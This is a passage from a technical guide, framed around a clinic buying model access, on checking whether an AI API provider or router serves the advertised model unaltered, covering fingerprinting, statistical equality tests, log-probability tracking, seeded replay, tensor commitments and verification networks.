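AEGIS needs the router's operator to install it. A dishonest operator has no reason to do so, but customers can refuse to use routers without it. Customers also lose some convenience, because AEGIS doesn't convert between providers' formats or add instructions. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so customers have to trust Amazon's hardware. Xie and colleagues leave physical attacks on the enclave out of their analysis.

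| Defence | Who has to adopt it | The altered prescription | Can the router read the notes? | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, screening and logs | Customer | May get through | Yes | Not reported |
| Sign-c | Customer and provider | The customer's program rejects it | Yes, unless the encryption layer is on | About 3 ms |
| AEGIS | Customer and router operator | The operator can't make the change | No | About 6 ms |

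Sign-c and AEGIS both assume that the provider is honest. If the provider itself drafted a prescription for ibuprofen, sign-c would put a valid signature on it and AEGIS would deliver it unchanged.

Since providers don't yet sign, the clinic's simplest protection is to buy from the provider directly. If it needs a router, it can look for an attested one and let the assistant save drafts but not issue prescriptions. The approval screen should show the doctor the drug and dose from the tool call itself, because the accompanying text may describe a different prescription.

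## Testing from outside which model is answering

Even if the clinic buys directly from the provider, it may get answers from a cheaper model than the one it pays for. The clinic can't inspect the provider's machines or rely on the model name that comes with each answer, so it has to judge the model by its answers.

A single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it, because the provider's software normally picks each token at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so two copies of a model should give identical answers, but in practice they don't. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to API services for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware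 and on the other requests a machine is processing, can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and the texts diverge from there.

The clinic therefore needs a statistical test. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest provider, and its power is how often it flags a dishonest one. A test with 5% power and a 5% false-alarm rate is useless because it flags honest and dishonest providers equally often.

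### Names and exam scores

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four open models 500 times each. The models named only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or quantization, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also change the model's answer with a system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the user's text. When Cai and colleagues told three models from other developers that they were Meta's Llama, the models generally said they were.

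Exam scores are harder to fake and can show that a much smaller model is answering. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got 78.2% of questions right on the MMLU exam, and the 8-billion-parameter version got 62.8%. On 100 questions, the smaller model would get about 15 fewer right, while chance usually moves a score by only about four.

Quantization barely changes the score. An 8-bit copy of the larger model got 77.8%, compared with 78.2% for the original. Scores also varied between runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. Comparing one full run of each version gives

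0.33 / √(0.14² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.6 standard deviations.

About one time in ten, two runs of the same model on MMLU would differ by as much as the original model and its 8-bit copy did, even though the benchmark has 14,042 questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher than the original. A provider that keeps its temperature setting secret can also blame a low score on the temperature.

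### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting looks for patterns in a model's writing that distinguish it from other models. A program trained on writing samples can tell models from different families apart about 98% of the time, and different sizes of the same model about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained such programs to distinguish original models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

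LLMmap, a widely used fingerprinting tool, sends a fixed set of prompts chosen because models respond to them differently. It converts the replies into a list of numbers and finds the known model whose list is closest. It can suggest which model is answering, but only from the models in its library.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, identify models by asking them for random numbers and strings, because models are poor at choosing randomly. One model might answer "7" to half of all requests for a random digit, while another might give "4" most often. Among 17 models, their tool identified the right one 68% of the time after one reply and 98% after 32.

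*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows to test which model is answering. It detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 commercial endpoints (each one model at one service) and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. Because there were only 16 honest comparisons, the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

A service can also switch models during a conversation. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan et al., 2026) tests for this with a 25-turn conversation. The user states a preference early on, changes it halfway through and asks about it at the end, with unrelated topics in between. A wrong answer may mean that another model took over, or that the service dropped part of the conversation to save tokens. The paper's audit of ten commercial routers found both silent model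 substitutions and lost context.

Fingerprints work best when small changes to a model don't affect them, so that the model is still recognisable after further training. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a customer checking for quantization instead needs a test that detects small changes.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

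For a published model, the clinic can run its own copy of the weights and check whether the provider's answers come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both sources. They then calculate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (similarity within the copy's answers) + (similarity within the provider's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets).

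Each term is the average similarity over pairs of answers, where the similarity of a pair is the number of positions at which both answers have the same token or character.

Suppose that answers were a single word. The trusted copy says "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, while a substitute says "no" 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time. The chance that two answers match is:

- two from the copy: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
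- two from the substitute: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52
- one from each: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the provider ran the same model as the clinic, the MMD would be 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.82 = 0.

With real samples, the MMD is rarely zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a larger MMD than the original, the test flags the provider.

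Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with ten answers each. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models that leave a hidden statistical mark in their text. Power was lower when they compared characters, which the clinic would probably have to do because many services return only finished text. When the advertised model was Llama 3.1 8B, the test always detected the substitution of a 4-bit copy or GPT-4o-mini. It detected the 70-billion-parameter version 75% of the time but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

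They also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11, including every Perplexity endpoint. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. This doesn't show that Perplexity used another model, since unusual settings can also change answers a lot. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers say they didn't share the work with any audited company before publishing.

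### Ranking each answer

Model Equality Testing needs several answers to the same prompt, and a provider could notice the repetition. The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, sends each prompt to the provider only once:

1. The tester sends an ordinary prompt to the provider and gets one answer.
2. The trusted copy generates 100 answers to the same prompt.
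3. The trusted copy scores all 101 answers by how unexpected it finds their tokens.
4. The tester records the share of the copy's answers that score lower than the provider's, breaking ties at random.

If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the copy's answers. Over many prompts, the recorded shares should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1. To measure how uneven they are, the tester puts the n shares in increasing order, r₁ to rₙ, and calculates

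ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

With four prompts, evenly spaced shares would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give ω² ≈ 0.02. A model whose answers are mostly more surprising than they should be might produce shares of 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, which give ω² ≈ 0.41. Four prompts are far too few for a real test; Zhu and colleagues used 100.

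The test's power, averaged over every proportion of substituted answers from none to all, was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three small models, higher than that of Model Equality Testing in each case. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the average was 0.05, and neither method worked.

Both methods need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model such as Claude, the only reference is the developer's own API, so a customer can use it to test a router but not the developer.

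### Reading the model's probabilities

Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the text. If the model's chance of starting an answer with "No" falls from 90% to 88%, the clinic would need almost 2,000 answers to detect the change by counting, but with log-probabilities it might see the change in a few answers.

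*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x", requests one token and records its log-probabilities. These vary between identical requests, so the method compares averages. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

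They watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open models. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Two providers declined to explain the changes, and one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. Because the method compares an endpoint only with its own past behavior, it also misses a model that was substituted before monitoring began.

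The main obstacle is getting access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and a provider can stop returning them at any time.

### What each method misses

The table combines Cai and colleagues' results with those above.

| Method | A different or much smaller model | An 8-bit copy | How a provider can defeat it |
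|---|---|---|---|
| Asking its name | Reveals the family at best | Misses it | Add a system prompt |
| Exam scores | Usually detect it | Rarely detect it | Recognise the questions |
| Writing style | Usually detects it | Misses it | Mix in the right model |
| Model Equality Testing | Usually detects it | Detects some large models, rarely small ones | Mix in the right model |
| Log-probabilities | Detect it | Often detect it, with a trusted copy | Stop returning them |

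Cai and colleagues consider checking log-probabilities the strongest software method, but they say it isn't accurate enough because differences in hardware and software also change the log-probabilities. They conclude that no method based on software alone reliably catches a determined provider.

### Mixed traffic and recognised tests

A provider can send only some requests to a cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy of the model and 80% from the original, the detection rate of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

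A substitute that is easy to recognise is harder to hide this way. Suppose that a provider sends 10% of requests to a model whose answers the clinic can always recognise. Each probe has a 90% chance of missing it, so 30 probes all miss it with probability

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

If the substitute handles a share ε of requests and the clinic can recognise a share q of its answers, the chance that m probes all fail to detect it is (1 − εq)ᵐ. Zhang, Zhang and Qin use this formula to plan audits. If the substitute handles 10% of requests and the clinic recognises half of its answers, 30 probes miss it 21% of the time, and it takes 59 to bring that below 5%.

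The right model sometimes gives suspicious answers too. If it did so 1% of the time, a test that accused the provider when even one of 30 answers was suspicious would accuse an honest provider 26% of the time. The tester therefore has to wait for several suspicious answers, which takes more probes. When the right model and the substitute are very similar, halving the share of queries the substitute answers can quadruple the number of probes needed instead of doubling it.

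Providers' settings complicate this further. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for differences in temperature and other common settings. It calculates how surprising a trusted copy of the advertised model finds each answer:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / (standard deviation of the surprise).

A higher temperature makes all of an honest provider's answers more surprising, while occasionally substituting another model produces a few very surprising ones. So the test uses the temperature at which the z values add up to roughly zero, then counts the answers with z above 3. The limit on that count comes from running the real model with many legitimate settings.

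The table shows how often the test detected substitution when 10% of answers were substituted. It covers ordinary requests with the provider's default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 69% | 93% |
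| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own service | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 100% | 100% |

Across 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on the tester's own accelerator. But Mei and colleagues count some quantized versions among the legitimate settings, so a pass doesn't show that the provider runs the model at full precision.

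All of these calculations assume that the provider treats test prompts like any other request. A provider that recognises test prompts can send them all to the advertised model. The substitute then answers none of them, so the probability of missing it is (1 − 0)ᵐ = 1 for any number of test prompts m. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise tests by comparing incoming prompts with known exam questions. Fixed fingerprint prompts and requests for random digits are also easy to spot.

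Ordinary prompts are safer, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. A provider could also train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research that did this.

### The audit of shadow APIs

A shadow API is a router that resells access to a named model without documenting where the answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shadow APIs in the code that researchers publish with their papers. In papers from two major conferences, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of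 the services. Four of the 17 have since closed.

The researchers tested three of the more popular services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They bought access to the same eight models from each, which gave 24 endpoints, and used the developers' official APIs for comparison.

LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version. In a separate trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 such endpoints on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

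The individual matches are less certain. Six of the 11 pointed to a weaker model. For example, service H advertised GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The other five pointed to a different version or a stronger model, including GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would save a reseller no money at official prices.

LLMmap identified the GPT-5 endpoints at services A and E as GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. But on AIME, a mathematics competition, those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, got 3.3%. GLM-4-9B is therefore unlikely to have answered those questions. LLMmap may have picked the wrong model, or the services may have sent different requests to different models.

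The largest drop in quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, through Google's official API, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. Its accuracy on a test of legal reasoning fell by 40 to 43 points. Passing the check therefore doesn't make a service safe for a clinic to use. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but saved money by reducing or disabling the reasoning it does before answering. They haven't confirmed this, and the services could also have cut off text or altered prompts.

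The audit distinguishes three findings that are easy to confuse:

- Different behaviour means that the answers, scores or response times don't match the official API. It doesn't reveal the cause.
- Evidence of a different model requires a fingerprint that matches a specific alternative. Even then, the match supports the conclusion without proving it.
- A deceptive model claim means that a service sells one model while its fingerprint matches another. The researchers use this term for the mismatch and say that it doesn't establish intent.

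In everyday language, "deceptive" usually implies intent, so a clinic that borrowed the term could easily accuse someone of more than the evidence shows.

The endpoint results cover three services, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity, and the researchers don't extend them to the other 14. They also found no link between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, and conclude that customers can't rely on price as a sign of quality. But with 24 endpoints from three services, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

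### Innocent reasons for different answers

To an outside tester, a software fault can look like a provider mixing in a worse model. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse during the previous weeks. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

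A software fault can cause a real but unintended substitution of one model for another. Zhu and colleagues cite a bug report that the server in LM Studio, a program for running models, ignored the name of the requested model when only one model was running.

Model Equality Testing can exaggerate a harmless difference. Zhu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of Mistral's answers. This moved every character by one position, so the test flagged the service every time. After they restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

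Changed settings have similar effects. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool partly to a lower default level of reasoning. Mei and colleagues found that Qwen's developer applied a penalty that discourages repeated words. Their test flagged the developer's honest service up to 27% of the time until they included such penalties among the legitimate settings.

A change to a system prompt can be malicious. Chauvin and colleagues mention three 2025 incidents in which someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A test that detected the changes couldn't have distinguished these causes.

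Hosts of the same open model often differ as well. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared several hosts of one model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. In 2025 Moonshot released K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends the same requests to companies hosting its open Kimi K2 model and compares their tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Some hosts returned many calls in an invalid format. Moonshot advised hosts to update their inference software and correct the labels on tool calls, which suggests that it was looking mainly for faults rather than fraud. The clinic would notice such a fault when its assistant failed to save a draft prescription.

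### A test plan for the clinic

The clinic first needs a baseline. It can rent two accelerators for about $96 a day ($2 an hour each) and run the published 16-bit weights of its 70-billion-parameter model. It should use the provider's settings as far as it knows them. It should then run the whole test on a second set of answers from its own copy and, if possible, on answers from another host it has reason to trust. If either set fails, the test is too sensitive.

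For its test prompts, the clinic can write a few hundred questions about invented patients in the style its doctors use. It should keep them unpublished and send them from its normal account, mixed with real requests over several days. About 100 should have a known right answer, including some that require several steps of reasoning and some that require a tool call. These questions can reveal the kind of decline the audit found in Gemini, which a fingerprint would miss.

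The number of prompts depends on the smallest amount of cheating the clinic wants to catch. If 10% of answers come from another model family, 200 requests should be enough. Detecting a closely related model may take 400 or more, and the clinic may never detect an 8-bit copy from text alone. The clinic should choose the number of prompts and the threshold for failure before seeing any results. Otherwise, it could keep testing until something looks wrong.

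Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend at least 24 LLMmap probes, followed by Model Equality Testing and three or more separate runs of an exam. They would avoid any service that fails one of these tests. This is sensible for choosing among anonymous resellers, but it could also rule out good providers, because honest hosts of the same model often differ.

The clinic should repeat the test, because a provider can change models at any time. But repeated testing also produces more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a year of weekly tests has a

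1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

chance of flagging an honest provider at least once. If the clinic counts a failure only when a second test with new prompts also fails, the weekly rate drops to 0.25% and the yearly chance to about 12%. This helps against bad luck but not against a lasting harmless difference, such as a missing space, which would fail both tests. The clinic should therefore read some of the answers and save them all, with their dates and settings.

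| Result | What the clinic can say |
|---|---|
| No failure | The test found no difference large enough for it to detect during this period. |
| Two failures in a row | The service's answers differ from those of the clinic's copy at these settings. |
| Repeated failures, and both the fingerprint and the exam scores fit another model | The evidence is consistent with another model having answered. |
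| Internal records or an admission that the provider knowingly hid a substitute | The provider deceived its customers. |

After two failures, the clinic can send the provider its results and ask which weights, precision and settings it used. If the explanation is poor or the answers are worse, the clinic can change provider without accusing anyone of fraud. An accusation would need stronger evidence, some of which only the provider can supply.

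## Checking the computation with evidence from the provider

A provider can give its customers more to check than the text of its answers. For example, it can let them choose the random numbers its software uses or send them some of the model's hidden states. The simplest check is to rerun a request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, but they often differ even when the provider is honest.

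### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): 1,008 rounds to 1,010

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that the same request can give different results mainly because the batch size changes. The batch size is the number of requests that the server processes together. The doctor's question might share a machine with three other requests at one moment and forty the next. An accelerator adds up thousands of numbers for each entry of a matrix product. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum, but in a small one, several cores may share a sum and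 combine their partial results, which changes the order of the additions. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish, but the article found that this rarely matters when a model answers requests.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured tiny differences in embedding models when the batch size changed, about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers and 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers. But a long answer contains many near-ties between tokens, and differences this small can decide them. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

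A provider that cheats can therefore blame rounding for a different answer.

### Making a run repeatable

A kernel is a small program that an accelerator runs for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a server running a model with 8 billion parameters took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests instead of 26. The company hadn't tried hard to optimise the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work in SGLang, another program for serving models.

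Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that a provider can keep its ordinary, faster kernels if it records what determines the order of the additions:

- the type of accelerator
- the exact weights, in the quantized form that it serves
- how it divides the model among accelerators
- the versions of its software
- the batch size at each step

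Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. When all five matched, repeated runs gave results that were identical bit for bit. The exceptions were runs that used atomic additions, in which parallel cores add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found such additions only in certain kernels for models with integer weights, and in one case switching to another kernel solved the problem.

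A checker without the right accelerator can imitate that accelerator's rounding in software. Cankaya's emulator reproduced all 71 million numbers captured from one part of a small Qwen model as the model processed 4,000 tokens. The emulator covers only Nvidia's accelerators and doesn't yet handle models that use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, which include most leading models.

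The provider can store a hash of one hidden state from near the end of the computation instead of all these numbers. The hash would almost certainly change if anything earlier in the computation changed. Rounding can also reveal hidden work. If the provider secretly added someone else's requests to a batch, the batch size would no longer match its records, and the last digits of the computed numbers often wouldn't either.

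The checker also needs the exact file the provider runs. If the provider openly sells a 4-bit version, the supplier's 16-bit weights won't reproduce its numbers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular collections of quantized models in GGUF, a common file format. None included enough information for an outsider to recreate the quantized file exactly from the original weights. The clinic could download the quantized file and compare runs, but it would have to trust whoever made it.

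### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes Token-DiFR, a method that allows for small rounding differences, so the provider doesn't have to record batch sizes. It depends on how the software picks each token. The model gives every possible token a score. For each score, vLLM and many similar programs multiply a random number by the temperature and add the result. They then pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence.

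The check works as follows:

1. The clinic chooses a seed and sends it with the request.
2. The provider generates the answer using that seed.
3. The clinic feeds the request and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position in one pass.
4. At each position, the clinic adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token that the copy would have picked.
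5. It subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for the copy's token. If the tokens are the same, the difference is zero.
6. It averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Suppose that the temperature is 1 and the copy produces these numbers for the first word of an answer:

| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
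| "avoid" | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| "no" | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| "yes" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The copy picks "avoid". If the provider also returned "avoid", the difference is 0. If it returned "no", the difference is 0.2, which proves little by itself. If it returned "yes", the difference is 3.4, far more than rounding normally causes.

Knowing the seed nearly always leaves only one correct token. Otherwise, the provider could return any plausible token and say that chance had picked it. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the copy's exactly. They report that a few thousand tokens are enough to detect even 8-bit versions of the model, which tests based on text alone usually miss.

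The clinic has to choose the seed itself. A provider that chose the seed could try hundreds until one produced the answer it wanted.

### How reliable the replay is

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of cheats a test catches against its rate of false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that a random sample from a cheating provider gets a higher suspicion score than a random sample from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. For example, if honest samples score 1, 2 and 4 and cheating samples score 3, 5 and 6, the cheating sample scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9 ≈ 0.89.

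For a 4-bit copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC was above 0.999 with 300 tokens, or about three 100-token replies to the doctor. But the AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag many honest providers. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the result on the same scale was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. The clinic should therefore collect about 1,000 tokens before it complains.

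Smaller changes took longer to detect. A provider can save memory by storing the model's key-value cache with 8 bits per number, and detecting this reliably took up to 10,000 tokens. At the same strict thresholds, the standard test failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 because honest runs on different types of accelerator varied too much. When the provider and checker used the same type, the test detected the change within a few thousand tokens.

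If a provider doesn't accept seeds, the clinic can set the temperature to zero so that random numbers don't affect the answers. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra formatted conversations with an older template, which probably explains much of their difference.

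A dishonest provider could pass this version of the test by running the right model only when the temperature is zero. Both versions also require a copy of the weights, so the developer of a closed model can use Token-DiFR to look for faults on its own servers, but no one else can use it to test that model.

### Sending part of the hidden states

Hidden states may show a small difference in the calculation even when the provider and the checker get the same token. In Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a compressed version of its hidden states. Both sides multiply each hidden state by the same random matrix to get a short list of perhaps eight or 32 numbers. This roughly preserves the distance between the hidden states, so the checker can compare the short lists instead. Activation-DiFR detected the 4-bit copy with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

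But the provider could write the answer with a cheap model and then run the right model over the finished text, which would produce genuine hidden states for an answer the right model never wrote. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the saving, since the provider has to run the right model anyway. Their own figures suggest otherwise, because a model reads a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one. If the substitute costs a sixth as much to run and reading costs a quarter as much as writing, cheating costs

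1/6 + 1/4 ≈ 42%

of what honest service would. Checking the tokens against a seed as well would expose the substitute.

TOPLOC, another method from 2025, has the same weakness. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the final hidden state and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker needs the model's weights and an accelerator to recompute these values. Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models and misses small changes such as quantization.

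Instead of rerunning the model, SVIP uses a small trained classifier to judge whether data from the provider came from the right model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested SVIP and TOPLOC against its own method. SVIP took 5.6 milliseconds to check an answer, but the provider had to send 20 KB per token, and training the classifier took 261 minutes for each model. SVIP caught 67% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. Both scores come from a competing team that designed some of the attacks. SVIP also doesn't cryptographically link the data to the computation, so a provider that learned to imitate the right data could run any model.

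### Committing to the whole run and checking samples

Baser and colleagues' method, TensorCommitments, lets a checker without an accelerator examine parts of the run:

1. The provider runs the model and sends a commitment to the hidden states from every layer.
2. The checker then chooses some layers and some numbers within them.
3. The provider reveals those numbers and the ones they depend on, with proofs that they match the commitment.
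4. The checker recomputes the chosen numbers from the model's weights, allowing for rounding.

The provider has to commit before it learns which numbers the checker wants, so it can't prepare correct values for those alone.

The commitment treats the numbers as points on a curve. Suppose that the hidden states contain the numbers 2, 5 and 10 in positions 1, 2 and 3. They lie on the curve f(x) = x² + 1. If the number in position 2 really is 5, then f(x) − 5 is divisible by x − 2:

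x² + 1 − 5 = (x − 2)(x + 2).

If the provider claimed that the number was 6, the division would leave a remainder. The checker tests the equation at one secret point. At x = 10, for example, the two sides are 101 − 5 = 96 and 8 × 12 = 96. Anyone who knew the secret point could choose values that made a false claim fit there. The method therefore relies on a one-time setup in which whoever generates the point destroys it without telling anyone. (Real systems use curves in several variables and conceal the point inside the published values.)

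A run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model took 10.165 seconds. TensorCommitments added about 0.1 seconds (0.97%) for the provider and 12 milliseconds for the checker. It caught 96% of the attacks in the main comparison and 90% of 4-bit substitutions.

Baser and colleagues state that the method doesn't prove the whole computation correct. If the checker chooses an altered layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's numbers is noticeably wrong, and the checker samples k of them, the chance of catching the cheat is at least

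p × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ).

With p = 50%, ρ = 10% and k = 20, this is about 44%. If only one number in a million is wrong, it is close to zero.

The choice of layers to check also matters. When the checker always examined the layers with the most influence on the answer, a provider that knew this could cheat in other layers and was never caught, though only 4% of its attacks changed the output. When the checker chose layers at random, 20% of attacks went undetected, and 11% of all attacks both went undetected and changed the output.

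### Networks in which strangers check each other

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, designed a network in which many independent computers, or nodes, earn money by running models for strangers. Nobody in the network has to be trustworthy individually, so the nodes check each other:

1. A publicly verifiable lottery chooses one node to answer and several to check. The requests look alike, so a node shouldn't be able to tell which job it has.
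2. The answering node signs a commitment to its hidden states.
3. Each checking node runs the model over the request and the finished answer, and commits to its own hidden states before it sees the other node's.
4. The checking nodes compare the two sets and vote.
5. The lottery picks random numbers from the hidden states for the checking nodes to reveal. A node whose numbers are wrong loses money that it deposited when it joined.

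The last step deals with lazy checkers. Because most answers are computed honestly, a node could save money by approving everything without running the model, but it would then have no correct hidden states to reveal.

Wang and colleagues assume that most nodes in the network are honest, but a small group of checkers can still have a hostile majority. If 30% of nodes are hostile and the lottery picks three checkers, at least two of them are hostile with probability

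3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%.

With 21 checkers the chance falls to 2.6%, but the network does seven times as much checking. A rejected node can ask a larger group to check again, which protects honest nodes from hostile checkers. This helps customers less when a hostile group accepts a wrong answer, because the node that cheated won't appeal. An honest checker could still expose the error with a zero-knowledge proof, but that takes far more computation than an ordinary check.

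Wang and colleagues give different figures for the overhead of checking, namely 0.78%, about 1% and 3.5%. When they timed a 7-billion-parameter model, producing the answer took 1,278 milliseconds and a checking pass took 33. Three checkers on similar hardware would therefore add about 8% to the computation, even if they ran at the same time.

The clinic shouldn't use such a network for patient notes. Every node that checks the start of the model receives the text, and the others receive hidden states from which an attacker can often recover the text.

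### Proofs that don't reveal the weights

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular set of weights turned a request into an answer without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then produces a proof for each answer. The checker can verify the proof without rerunning the model, and under standard cryptographic assumptions the provider can't feasibly forge one.

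Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. To check that two matrices A and B multiply to C, for example, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. Suppose that the provider claims

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon starts a new row. With r = (1, 10), both A(Br) and Cr equal (239, 543). If the provider had changed the 50 in C to 51, the last number of Cr would be 553 and the check would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

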